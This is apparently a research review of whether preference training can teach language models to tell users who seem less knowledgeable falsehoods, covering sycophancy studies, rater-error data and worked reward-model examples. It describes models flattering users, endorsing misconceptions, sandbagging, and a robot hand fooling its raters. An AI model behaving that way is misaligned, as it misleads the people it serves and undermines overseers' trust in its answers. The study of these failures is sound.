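# Do reward models learn to fit the truth of an answer to how knowledgeable the user seems?

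## The question and how preference training works

Preference training is one of the stages that turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, a person or another model judges which is better, and further training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quality of the judgements limits the quality of the result, and people sometimes prefer a false answer. Less knowledgeable people may approve of errors that an expert would catch, and the way people write often shows how much they know. One hypothesis is therefore that training on such approval could produce a model that is accurate with people who seem able to check its answers and repeats familiar errors to everyone else.

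*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) borrows a common misconception from a test of truthfulness, that cracking your knuckles a lot can give you arthritis. Two users might ask about this in different ways. One asks whether habitual manipulation of the finger joints raises the incidence of osteoarthritis in the hand, and the other types "dose craking ur nuckels giv you arthritis". The true answer is that knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis. A false answer is that it wears the joints down over the years, so it is best to stop. A rheumatologist would reject the false answer, but someone who has heard the warning since childhood might prefer it, since it matches what they already believe and comes with sensible-sounding advice. Could training on judgements from both the rheumatologist and the believer teach a model to give the true answer to the user with the medical vocabulary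 and the false one to the user with the spelling mistakes?

### From judgements to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method's standard three-step recipe. First, developers teach the model to answer questions. After its initial training on text (pretraining), a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model on example answers, which produces the starting version of the policy, the model that writes the answers.

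In the next step, preference collection, the policy produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to look better than the other, and both may be wrong. He also lists an unsettled question about data collection, which he traces to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The question is whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers, given that people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Labelling is author-coupled when the writer of the prompt also judges the answers, and independent when somebody else does.

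Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer the policy will write during training, so developers fit a reward model to predict their choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

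$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that raters should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

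averaged over all the labelled pairs. Truth appears nowhere in this expression. If most raters of a given prompt pick the false answer, then a reward model that fits them well will score the false answer higher.

In the last step the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process tends to go off the rails, because the policy drifts into strange text that happens to earn high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

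$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is its frozen starting version. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*_KL measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and the constant β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard pattern, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

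Lambert also derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power *r(x, y)*/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two particular answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves a simple rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{true}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{false}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{true}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{false}\mid x)} \; e^{\,\Delta(x)/\beta}, \qquad \Delta(x) = r(x,\text{true}) - r(x,\text{false}).$$

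The quantity Δ is the reward gap. Training pushes the model towards the true answer when Δ is positive and towards the false one when it is negative. In an invented example, the starting model favours the truth about knuckles by four to one on both versions of the question, and β is 0.5. A gap of +1 on the specialist's prompt raises the odds to about thirty to one, while a gap of −1 on the misspelled prompt makes the false answer nearly twice as likely as the true one. If β is 2, the same negative gap only lowers the odds to about 2.4 to one, so the true answer remains more likely. Real training runs approach this optimum without reaching it, but the reward gap still pushes them in the same direction.

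### The reward model sees the prompt too

The gap in that rule depends on the prompt *x*, and the hypothesis relies on this. A reward model needs the prompt to judge whether an answer is good. For example, "Paris" is correct if the prompt asks for the capital of France, but not if it asks for the capital of Italy. The prompt also contains evidence about who is asking, such as spelling, vocabulary and any mention of the writer's job, and nothing in the architecture separates that evidence from the question.

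The reward model can also pick up signs of the user's knowledge from the start. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal summary of prompt and answer into a score. If the language model has learned to tell expert prose from a hurried text message, the reward model inherits that ability. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model built this way can also inherit signals unrelated to what raters care about, and amplify them.

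The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model that subtracted a point from every answer to a misspelled question would therefore fit the labels equally well and train the same policy. A competence cue (anything in the prompt that suggests how much the user knows) can cause harm only if it changes the gap between the scores of the true answer and the false one.

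Developers have extended this recipe considerably since 2022. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result, which doesn't depend on what a rater knows. Some train the policy directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation. The same concern applies there because the prompts and labels are the same. Models now supply many of the labels, and according to Lambert, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and machine preferences they use. Learned reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model taken from another project, and it collects no new human labels. Reusing a reward model in this way would also carry over any dependence on the user that the model had learned from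 its own training data.

### Form, substance and what lies between

Users who differ in knowledge should often get different answers. The person with the medical vocabulary may want terms like "incidence" and "osteoarthritis" and a comment on how good the studies are, while the other may be better served by one plain sentence. Both answers can be true and can correct the same mistake. This is adapting the form, which means changing an answer's vocabulary, length or depth while keeping what it asserts true.

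Preference training is good at adapting answers to the user. Lambert treats style as a large part of what it adds, and gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one might both recommend practice and sleep, but the user would react to them very differently. A reward model that favoured the warm reply for an anxious prompt and the blunt one for a brisk prompt would be using the prompt as intended. So reward scores that depend on the user are not by themselves evidence of a problem.

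Adapting the substance means changing which claims the answer asserts, corrects or leaves out according to who is asking. A clear example is telling one user that knuckle cracking is harmless and another that it causes arthritis. Omissions are harder to classify, because every short answer leaves something out. Dropping the details of the studies for a reader who did not ask for them is a matter of depth. But if the answer to the misspelled question recommends hand stretches and a doctor's visit for joint pain and never mentions arthritis, the user still believes the myth that the specialist's answer corrected, even though every sentence is true. A workable rule is to treat an omission as a change in substance when the missing piece was the answer to the question or the correction of a mistake in it. A test that counts only false statements will miss these omissions.

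### Sycophancy and two kinds of sandbagging

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts call for correction. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model produced an extreme version. Lambert recounts that when a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model warmly agreed. Such responses are triggered by something the user believes or wants to hear. User-dependent sandbagging, by contrast, means giving less accurate answers to users who seem less able to check them, and it can happen when the user has expressed no opinion, as in the bare question about knuckles.

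Sycophancy and sandbagging differ most clearly when a confident expert is wrong. If a rheumatologist writes that knuckle cracking obviously causes arthritis, a sycophantic model agrees, while a model that only sandbags less educated users would likely correct the claim. The two can also be hard to distinguish. Park and colleagues describe a sycophancy test in which the prompt included a user's biography but not the user's view on the political question that followed. Models tended to give the opinion one would expect from someone with that background. Inferring a person's politics from a biography is similar to inferring their knowledge from their spelling.

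Park and colleagues nonetheless classify sandbagging as a form of imitation, separate from sycophancy. In the text that models learn from, questions in textbook prose tend to get textbook answers, and questions full of typos tend to get worse ones. A model that continues this pattern will give worse answers to worse-looking questions before any rater has expressed a preference. This is a serious rival explanation, so observing the behaviour in a chatbot would not show that preference training caused it.

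The word "sandbagging" has since taken on another meaning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that strategically under-represent their abilities, for instance by failing a test of dangerous knowledge when instructed to hide that knowledge. The paper credits the term to the work that introduced that test, but the user-dependent sense is older. In the newer sense, the model aims to look weak to an evaluator. User-dependent sandbagging doesn't require that aim and could be just a statistical pattern that scored well in training.

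### Where the worry came from

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) illustrates the general fear that models trained on approval will pursue approval. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some of the candidates are "Sycophants", who will do whatever keeps the child happy in the short term. The child cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good, so the interview may well select a Sycophant. Human raters are in the child's position whenever a model knows more than they do. Cotra describes the same mechanism in a hypothetical financial adviser model that learns to put clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful.

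In another post from that year, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra suggests that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had absorbed enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, and asks how people who know less than the model could train it to give the best advice it can. One proposal in the post is "sandwiching", in which non-experts try to reproduce experts' judgements with whatever help can be devised. Comparing their judgements with the experts' shows how well the help has worked.

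Cotra also records the optimists' reply that a model rewarded for honesty on the questions people can check will probably be honest on the rest too, because "answer everything honestly" is the easiest policy for training to find. This is a fair argument when raters give no judgment or are unsure. It is weaker when raters confidently label the false answer as better, because an honest policy then loses reward and a policy that predicts the rater's mistake gains it.

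*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) brought to a wider readership the idea that a model might distinguish between more and less knowledgeable judges. It discusses sycophancy alongside sandbagging, which it describes as being more willing to endorse common misconceptions when the user appears less educated. Bowman's explanation is that a more capable model is better at recognising the particular circumstances in which it is trained, and so is more likely to learn behaviour that fits only those circumstances. The term "sandbagging" came from Perez and colleagues, who ran the first test in 2022. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) could not reproduce their result.

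### What has to be true

For preference training to produce user-dependent sandbagging, four things have to hold together.

1. Raters' errors depend on their knowledge. If experts and laypeople fell for the same false answers, a model would have nothing to gain from telling them apart.
2. Prompts carry cues to that knowledge. The knowledge that matters is the rater's, while the cues come from whoever wrote the prompt. Under author-coupled labelling these are the same person. Under independent labelling some other link has to connect them, such as raters who try to judge as the user would.
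3. The reward model uses the cues. It has to score the pair of answers differently for different users, by enough to push the reward gap below zero for some of them, and how much is enough depends on how often the raters behind each kind of prompt are fooled.
4. The policy acts on them. It has to pick up the same cues in the prompts of real users and change what it asserts, against the pull of the penalty. The false answer also needs some probability in the starting model, since training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never writes.

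A model can learn this without having a theory of its users or any wish to mislead them. Park and colleagues describe an experiment that used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera because raters approved when it appeared to be grasping the ball, even though the system had no idea that anyone was watching.

Even if the chain breaks, the model may not be honest. If raters without expertise prefer the myth about knuckles, and the reward model does not use any cues about who is asking, it gives the higher score to whichever answer won more comparisons. When the myth wins, training pushes the model to give the false answer to the rheumatologist as well.

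## What raters reward and how their knowledge changes it

The first step of the hypothesis is that raters' errors depend on their knowledge. A clean test would show experts and non-experts the same pairs of answers, with the truth established in advance and each rater's knowledge of the subject recorded. No study so far meets all these conditions, but together the studies roughly separate errors that depend on expertise from errors that nearly everyone makes.

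### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers so that they would know in advance which ones were accurate. They took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each. Some versions were correct. Others contained minor factual errors (an invented name, a wrong number), major ones (advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress), or the spelling and grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. They read all the answers and edited those that didn't meet the specification.

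Two groups judged the results. The first was 377 crowdworkers in the United States, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The interface made them wait at least 20 seconds before answering. The second was 20 people whom the paper calls experts because each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each.

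Wu and Aji summarise the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The difference between two ratings therefore gives the share of contests that one kind of answer should win against the other, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Contest | Crowdworkers | Master's-degree holders |
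|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats long answer with several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats long answer with several major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Short correct answer beats long answer with one minor error | 35% | 35% |
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long correct answer beats long answer with spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |

The comparison between a short correct answer and a long one full of major errors matters most for training, because the two groups disagree about which is better. Crowdworkers favour the long answer, and their choices correspond to a reward gap (short minus long) of about −0.3. Graduates favour the short one, with a gap of about +0.8. Training on the crowdworkers' labels would therefore push a model towards long answers with major errors, such as 100 words of advice recommending ten cups of coffee.

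Elsewhere the degree made little difference. Both groups preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one, by the same margin, and both liked length about equally when neither answer had anything wrong with it. When Wu and Aji counted decisions by length directly, though, the graduates had a weaker bias towards long answers. The graduates' figures are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons spread across twelve kinds of answer. Agreement between the two groups barely exceeded chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

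It is also doubtful that knowledge explains the difference over major errors. Wu and Aji deliberately chose questions that need no special expertise, and almost anyone who read the coffee answer closely would see the problem. The graduates may have read more carefully. Even when the crowdworkers rated accuracy separately from helpfulness and language in a second round, they put short answers with major errors (955 Elo points) almost level with short correct ones (963) on accuracy.

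Crowds can judge truth better than this. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), workers rated the truthfulness of statements that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and the median rating was higher for statements the fact-checkers had found more truthful. But those workers were asked specifically about truth, and the researchers combined several workers' scores for each statement. A typical preference label comes from one person weighing all of an answer's qualities at once.

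### Missed facts and confident prose

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare language models, and its votes feed a widely cited leaderboard. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor who writes a prompt also judges the answers. The visitor sees two answers side by side without the models' names and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad".

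*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the platform, compares votes in a random sample of 160 contests with the judgements of graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students had to check facts using outside sources such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. Voters agreed with a given student between 73% and 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 90% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced a much weaker model, Llama-2-13B, and 79% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper attributes most of the gap between voters and students to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors, which lowered the stronger model's win rate. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the votes, compared with 87% to 89% of the students' judgements. The students had more time and better sources than the voters, but the study did not match them to topics they knew.

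Raters can miss many factual errors even when they have access to a search engine. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark specific kinds of error in model answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Judging by the pay rates, workers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. The researchers carefully labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers marked them in 20.3%.

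Confident wording made this worse. For some answers, the researchers had added a hidden instruction telling the model to write as if it knew the subject very well or as if it were unsure. In the assertive answers, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2% while the researchers' figure rose to 24.6%. Of the three levels of confidence, this was the one where the crowdworkers found the fewest errors and the researchers found the most. In the hesitant answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

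Raters also let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. When Hosking and colleagues included an answer that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge the facts in absolute terms. Other crowdworkers gave the answers a single score for overall quality, as preference training usually requires. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68.

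The people who produced the researchers' labels knew what the study was looking for, and the researchers concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The labelers also marked errors without recording which answers they preferred, so it remains open whether a specialist who catches every error would still favour the more confident of two true answers.

### Specialists in their own fields

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with at least a bachelor's degree and some work experience in one of seven fields, from biology to law. These experts judged paragraph-length answers to questions in their own field, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and wrote out their reasons. One marked an answer down for wrongly saying that blood thinners break up clots. Even an attentive reader would find that error hard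 to spot without the relevant knowledge.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had labelled data for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for specialists and 6 times for crowdworkers. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups and equally common in each, so expertise doesn't seem to change this preference either.

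However, the two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The crowdworkers also had source documents and tended to check whether a document supported a statement. They preferred shorter, more direct answers, the opposite of what Wu and Aji found. So people without expertise don't always prefer longer answers. Their preference probably depends on the task and on what else they can easily judge.

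Specialists disagree with each other too. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 in history to 0.40 in economics on Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to people weighing the same merits differently. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) addresses this by having specialists mark the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions, since an overall preference does not show which errors an answer contains.

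The best direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, with each pair judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines these experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

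The 9.2% can't be attributed to expertise alone, because experts also disagree with each other. Across the full dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) puts overall agreement among MultiPref's raters at a weighted kappa of only 0.268. Two new pairs of experts would therefore also contradict each other on some items, but Jha doesn't report how often. The 9.2% also depends on the rule for split votes. Other rules, applied to all the pairs, put the share of opposite winners anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8%.

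A reversal also doesn't show that the crowdworkers were misled by a false answer, since the experts may have chosen the more complete of two true answers. MultiPref records which answer each rater found more truthful, which would allow a sharper test, but Jha compares only the overall preferences.

Jha also had three openly available language models judge a sample of the same pairs. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with a model may therefore still get judgments closer to those of crowdworkers than to those of experts. This may be because the models learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no record of their training data and could not check.

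### Which studies recorded what the rater knew

Mistakes caused by inattention would not support the hypothesis, since a careless rater's own prompts may show no sign of carelessness. It therefore matters what information each study collected about its raters, which was mostly very little. Wu and Aji recorded raters' degrees but did not relate them to the questions. Hosking and colleagues selected workers by native language and approval record. Chatbot Arena's comparison includes no information about voters' knowledge, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that anyone can use the site without registering. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study, in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, and in MultiPref held degrees in the relevant subject, but a biology degree is a loose guide to whether someone knows the answer to a particular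 question about clots.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checking system and reported how familiar each claim had been beforehand. People who knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge, but they agreed with the AI about as often as people who knew nothing (53.5% versus 55.7% when the system gave no explanation).

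That is weak evidence against the first step of the hypothesis. Participants had full knowledge of a claim just 2.5% of the time, so there were hardly any experts to compare. The figures also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so informed people could have accepted more of the correct advice and rejected more of the incorrect advice without changing their total rate of agreement.

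Anecdotal evidence in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points the other way. The researchers checked a sample of 50 user conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Most of the conversations involved no factual claims because people were asking for recommendations or discussing feelings and opinions. Any penalty for ignorance in preference data would have to come from the minority of prompts where factual accuracy matters.

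### Persuasive agreement and true corrections

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case that they do. After finding sycophancy in five AI assistants, the researchers looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences.

GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then used these features to predict which answer the human rater chose. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but being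 truthful also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The feature for matching beliefs combined users' stated and implied views because the regression could not reliably separate the two.

In a second experiment, which set agreement against truth, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. To make the test hard, they used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts at a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

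Crowdworkers behaved similarly. Five of them judged each pair without internet access, and they tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The labelling was independent, so these raters had no stake in being agreed with. Their mistakes look more like an inability to tell a good argument from a bad one, which the hypothesis requires. However, a misconception counted as hard if Claude 2 had given it a high probability of being true. Nobody recorded which raters knew the facts, so the experiment cannot show that the mistakes came from those who didn't.

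The researchers also put a user's explicit request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, and the same reward model then selected truthful answers more often. A user's words can therefore shift the reward gap, at least when they ask for the truth outright. With or without the request, the reward model fell far short of a perfect judge. On the hardest misconceptions, when a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers and the reward model picked the best without the added request, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge of truth.

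Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced two of the measured forms.

### How much agreement the data rewards

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, but the feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression covered agreement with both correct and incorrect users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two cases. They built an automated grader that labels each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and so on, then rates the response's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A binary flag marks inappropriate agreement, where the response should have corrected or qualified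 a claim but did not. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters in five countries. The main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

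| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters lean modestly towards agreeable answers, and much of this lean occurs where agreement is warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to push back on a user who was right. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. But a reward model trained mostly on users who are right could still learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility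 but did not train a model on the three datasets to test it.

The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. When users sounded defensive or wanted validation, they or the raters generally preferred the more agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, when the user was wrong but open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points.

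### What the labelling instructions may explain

Raters for the three datasets had different tasks. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were the users, and chose whatever they liked. Community Alignment was designed to collect diverse values, and its raters may have judged answers more by their values than by personal satisfaction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles account for part of the difference. A rater who is the user, or imagines being the user, has more reason to welcome agreement.

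The candidate answers also differed between datasets. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, each set of candidate answers in that dataset was deliberately varied, because ordinary samples from a model are too alike to reveal what people want. The gap between the datasets remains even when the many ties in agreeableness are excluded. The preferred answer was then the more agreeable one in 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment.

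We still can't attribute this difference to the instructions alone, because the conversations differed too. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involved users' beliefs about themselves, against 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had more false claims and more defensive users than HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's raters were also susceptible to agreeable falsehoods. Among those in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, although this rests on only 375 comparisons. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require an experiment that gave raters the same answers under different instructions.

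Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models and found the same overall pattern. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena stayed between 7 and 11 points and Community Alignment between 1.5 and 3.4, even though the graders often disagreed about individual pairs.

The study has two gaps that matter for the hypothesis about knowledge. It recorded whether users were open to criticism but not what they or the raters knew about the subject. It also graded only conversations in which the user made a claim, which leaves out questions without a claim, like the one about knuckles.

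### A rubric experiment

The study's second experiment tested instructions directly, with a language model as the rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with a catalogue of about 3,600 values found in real conversations with an AI model. They picked 20 that seemed most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote a scoring guide (a rubric) for each value, and its instructions did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also made an opposite rubric for each value that played the value down.

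The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. They tested each trained copy on about 3,300 messages in which a user presses a false or distorted claim. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress it, a gap of 2.95 points. Under a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.89%.

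All 20 values showed a gap in the same direction, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. The largest gap, for supportiveness, reached 5.98 points. When 20 values were drawn at random instead, the gaps went in both directions, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. It does show that changing the rater's instructions, while holding the rater's knowledge constant, is enough to alter how often a trained model corrects its users.

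### User profiles and agreement

The third experiment involved no training. Many assistants now store information about their users and add it to each prompt, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such a profile affects 14 existing models, including GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They used 3,298 messages written in the voices of 953 invented people, each meant to tempt the model to endorse a false, harmful or distorted claim. The models answered each message on its own and again with various kinds of added context.

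Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone does not explain the rise. Long conversations with personal content raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they were someone else's. When any of these long conversations came between the profile and the message, the profile's own effect shrank to about 2 to 4 points.

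Models change which claims they endorse depending on who seems to be asking. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because invented people reveal their traits more clearly than real ones do, and the researchers designed the messages to exploit those traits. The profiles included occupation and education, but the experiment did not vary these separately, so it cannot show whether models yield more to people who seem to know less. One tactic in the messages suggests that models could also yield more to people who seem to know more. The user stretches credentials in one field to cover a claim in another, and a profile that confirms the credentials gives the model a reason to defer.

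## How a reward model can come to depend on who is asking

Who labels which prompts determines whether a difference between experts and novices reaches the reward model. In an invented example, raters compare two answers to the question about knuckles, one true and one repeating the arthritis myth. Experts prefer the true answer with probability 0.9 and novices with probability 0.35. Each group makes up half the population, and everyone judges the answers to their own prompts, so the labelling is author-coupled.

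### The same labels with and without a cue

Suppose first that all prompts look alike, whoever wrote them. The reward model then sees a single mixture of labels in which the true answer wins 62.5% of the time, the average of 90% and 35%. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the reward gap that best fits a preference rate *p*:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 62.5% of labels prefer the true answer, the reward gap is +0.51 in its favour, so training favours the truth for every user. Novices get a better answer than most of them would have chosen, because the experts' labels also affect the reward on novices' prompts.

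If a prompt's wording always shows whether an expert or a novice wrote it, the reward model can fit the two groups separately. The gap is then +2.20 for experts and −0.62 for novices, even though the raters and their choices are the same as before.

Real cues are less reliable, since experts make typing errors and novices copy technical terms from articles. Suppose that someone who looks like a novice is one with probability 0.8. On such prompts the true answer wins 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 46% of comparisons, and the gap is −0.16. The gap changes sign when that probability is about 0.73. Below that, the cue still narrows the gap for people who look like novices, but the true answer gets the higher reward.

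Training pushes the reward model to use the cue because the cue helps it predict labels. Without the cue, it can predict at most 62.5% of the choices in this example. That rises to 66.5% with a cue that is right 80% of the time for both groups, and to 77.5% with a perfect cue. A developer who checked the reward model against fresh labels from the same raters would see the dependence on the user as an improvement. The pressure would be weaker in a real dataset, where few prompts involve a misconception that divides raters so sharply.

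To extend the example to the policy, suppose the starting model gives the true answer with probability 0.7 and the optimisation strength, 1/β in the training objective, is 2. Ideal training then multiplies the starting odds of seven to three by *e* to the power 2Δ.

| What the prompt reveals | Raters preferring the truth | Reward gap | True answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | +0.51 | 87% |
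| Certainly an expert | 90% | +2.20 | 99.5% |
| Certainly a novice | 35% | −0.62 | 40% |
| Looks like an expert (80% reliable) | 79% | +1.32 | 97% |
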